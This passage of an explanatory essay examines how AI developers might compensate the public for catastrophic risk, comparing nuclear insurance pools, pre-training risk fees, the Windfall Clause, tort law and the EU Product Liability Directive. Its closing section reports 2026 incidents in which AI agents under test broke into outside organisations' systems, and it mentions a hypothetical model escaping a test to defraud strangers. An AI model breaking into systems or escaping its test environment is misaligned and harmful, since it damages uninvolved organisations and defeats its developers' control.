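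AI insurers may not be able to do this equally well. Nuclear engineers can trace how a pump failure might lead to a meltdown, but Ball observes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. There are also about 95 large reactors in the United States, but only a handful of frontier AI companies. Four companies would each have to pledge $4 billion to match the nuclear pool. They could afford that now, but a catastrophe caused by one of them might wipe out the value of the other three when payment was due. A proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability", under which other frontier companies would pay what the responsible one could not, has the same weakness.

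Unlike Weil's punitive damages, insurance would pay the people whom an accident harmed, but only up to the limit. Trout thinks that a limit far above $200 billion would make developers less active but no more careful. At $10 million a life, $200 billion covers 20,000 deaths, or 2 per cent of the deaths in a disaster that kills a million people. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has already cost several times what the American nuclear pool contains, and the operator could pay only because the Japanese government advanced the money.

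In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), residents argued that it was unconstitutional to let companies build nuclear reactors beside them while capping what accident victims could recover. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because victims might otherwise have recovered even less from a bankrupt operator. This reasoning is persuasive if the reactors would have been built anyway. But if companies would not have built them without the cap, the residents were right that the cap exposed them to the risk.

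### Paying in advance

For a loss that no insurer or government could cover, Trout proposes charging developers a fee before they train each model above a certain size. The government would nominally insure them in return, but he admits that it could not pay after an existential catastrophe. The fee is in effect a tax on risk. On the earlier figures, a developer would pay $10 billion before training a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, whether or not any smaller accident followed. This avoids the problem of $500 billion awards.

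Trout would set the fee by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers would still gain by understating the risk, so he suggests ignoring each developer's own answers when calculating its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

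He would spend the money on safety research, adding public funds to what developers give to particular projects. Under the formula he favours, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. A project that gets $4 million from one developer would receive $4 million in all, while a project that gets $1 million from each of four developers would receive $16 million. The formula gives more to widely supported projects because wide support suggests that a project is useful to everyone.

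A state could instead divide the fee equally among the people at risk, which is McCarthy's rule of direct payment. If the fee were $10 billion, each of eight billion people would get $1.25. Few would notice the money, and delivering it might cost more than the payment. Spending the $10 billion on research that halved the risk from one model would save only $5 billion of expected loss, but if the research halved the risk from ten such models, it would save $50 billion. So there is a good case for spending the fee on research, on the grounds that this would do the most good. But creditors do not usually have to let debtors spend the money they are owed on a good cause.

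No company could pay the fee for the risks that some AI leaders accept. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a company with $131 billion could cover about a 1.6-in-a-million chance of extinction. For a 10 per cent chance, it would owe $8,000 trillion, many times the world's annual output. A developer who cannot pay also lacks the penniless hiker's excuse, unless other people need AI as urgently as she needed shelter.

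*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes more modest funds, modelled on guarantee schemes in finance and paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate people who could not win a lawsuit or would find suing too expensive. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that most legal liability depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, and some AI systems do things that nobody could foresee. Such a fund could help someone like the cabin owner whose stamps were ruined in a way that the hiker could not have foreseen.

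### Sharing the profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if these became extraordinarily large. The payments would depend on a company's profits as a share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company would give away nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

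If world output is $120 trillion a year, a company with profits of $2 trillion would give away about $171 billion, or $21 for every person alive. A company with profits of $100 billion would give away nothing, however dangerous its models were. Two equally profitable companies would pay the same amount, even if one had been careful and the other reckless. If a model killed everyone before the profits arrived, nobody would receive anything. The clause therefore shares gains rather than compensating people for risk, though it would still partly answer the complaint that the public runs the risk while shareholders keep the profits.

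A general tax on AI profits would make all success slightly less rewarding, including success at building safe systems, whereas a tax based on how dangerous a model is would specifically discourage danger. Taxes do have one advantage over promises, because companies cannot decide to stop paying them. OpenAI, for example, once capped its investors' returns and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. It abandoned the cap in 2025, although the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares.

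| Proposal | When developers pay | Who receives the money | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near-catastrophes | After a smaller accident | Its victims, and perhaps a safety fund | Deters, and overpays a few people |
| Nuclear model | Premiums before an accident, contributions after it | People harmed | Compensates for harm, up to a limit |
| Fee on each training run | Before training | Safety researchers | Deters, and may reduce the risk |
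| The same fee, shared equally | Before training | Everyone at risk | Compensates for the risk |
| Guarantee scheme | Depends on the scheme | People who cannot win a lawsuit | Compensates for harm |
| Windfall Clause | After enormous profits | The public | Shares gains |

Only the equal payment compensates everyone for the risk itself, but it would be the hardest to carry out. It could be combined with the nuclear model and the guarantee scheme, which cover harm that leaves survivors who can claim compensation.

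### Courts and borders

Ball argues against relying on tort law to govern the development of frontier AI. He reports that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, whereas the vaccine injury programme delivers about 85 per cent. Most cases end in a settlement or a dismissal, so they establish few facts and set few precedents. Juries can award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, this uncertainty made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for vaccine makers, day-care centres and even towns.

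Ball also thinks that claimants would sue the richest company rather than the most responsible one. In 2025 a Chinese start-up released Manus, an AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone had used it to cause serious damage, Ball says, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its part in the harm. Weil notes that in most American states a claimant can already collect full damages from one of several responsible companies, which can then recover the others' shares from them. This protects the victim, much as the owner of the drug is better off if he can charge the rescuers and leave them to recover the money from the child's family. But Anthropic would get little back if the start-up had no money.

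Ball's objections are strongest when a customer misuses a model. He compares AI to electricity, since nobody sues the power company when a criminal uses its electricity to run a computer. His objections are weaker when the model itself goes wrong, and he accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. He also worries that one bad ruling could delay American developers for months while China catches up. People who think developers are moving too fast would not consider all of that delay harmful.

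Ball and Weil disagree partly about who knows how to make AI safe. Weil likes liability because it leaves companies, rather than the government, to work out the right precautions, and makes them pay if they fail. Ball would have private bodies oversee developers and set the standards. Companies would then have clearer rules, but people injured by their customers might need another source of compensation, such as a guarantee fund.

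Most of the people at risk live outside the countries where the leading companies are based. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, she can probably sue the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American company owes her anything. She may also have to establish which country's courts can hear the case and which country's law applies. Compensation standards, courts and insurance markets differ widely between countries, so two people with the same injury from the same model could receive very different sums, or one could receive nothing.

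An international fund could pay both without establishing who was at fault, as the COVID-19 vaccine schemes did even in countries with weak courts. Tran thinks it is harder to decide who should finance it. If governments do, the public bears the losses while private companies keep the profits. She finds public money easier to justify where governments help to develop the technology or benefit directly from it. She also doubts that countries racing each other to build AI will agree on a common scheme.

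Such a debt between states has one small precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up and accepted 3 million. The two countries knew whose satellite it was and what the clean-up had cost, but the equivalent facts might not be known after an AI disaster.

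### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue an importer or representative inside it, which removes one of the obstacles Tran describes.

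The directive compensates only people who have suffered harm, such as an injury, damage to their property or the loss of their data, so it does not create a debt for risk alone. Businesses cannot claim under it. Manufacturers normally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter a great deal for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a developer's fault had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because agreement seemed unlikely. Claims based on a developer's fault still depend on each country's own law.

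In the United States, liability for AI depends mostly on state tort law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps in that law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from developers but gives injured people no new right to damages. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour a mixture of legal approaches to different AI harms and consider how the availability of insurance should affect what liability is reasonable. No American or European law makes a company pay people simply for exposing them to a risk of catastrophe.

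### After the break-ins of 2026

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is close to the case in which Ball had accepted that a developer should be liable. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish a full record of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defences against similar attacks. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

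Delangue asked for much more than compensation for his own company. Hugging Face's loss was mainly the work of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage, and he did not put a price on that. The computing power he requested would have benefited anyone such agents might attack next, so it resembled a contribution to Weil's safety fund.

The Next Web suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on the cause. If the agents escaped on their own, the whole field has a new problem and needs new tools. If an engineer set up the test badly, OpenAI owes "an apology rather than a fund". But if the hiker has to pay for a window that she was right to break, OpenAI can hardly owe Hugging Face less for the damage because an engineer made a mistake. The cause is more relevant to the $100 million, since OpenAI might reasonably ask why a single error should make it pay for everyone's defences.

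In early August, Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good talks" and that he did not want to sue (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026, a Russian report of the interview). He said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to spend years in court against the largest AI developers. No settlement seems to have become public since. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that the affair was costing OpenAI millions, but this is compensation only if Hugging Face receives the money. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations. It does not seem to have announced any payment to them.
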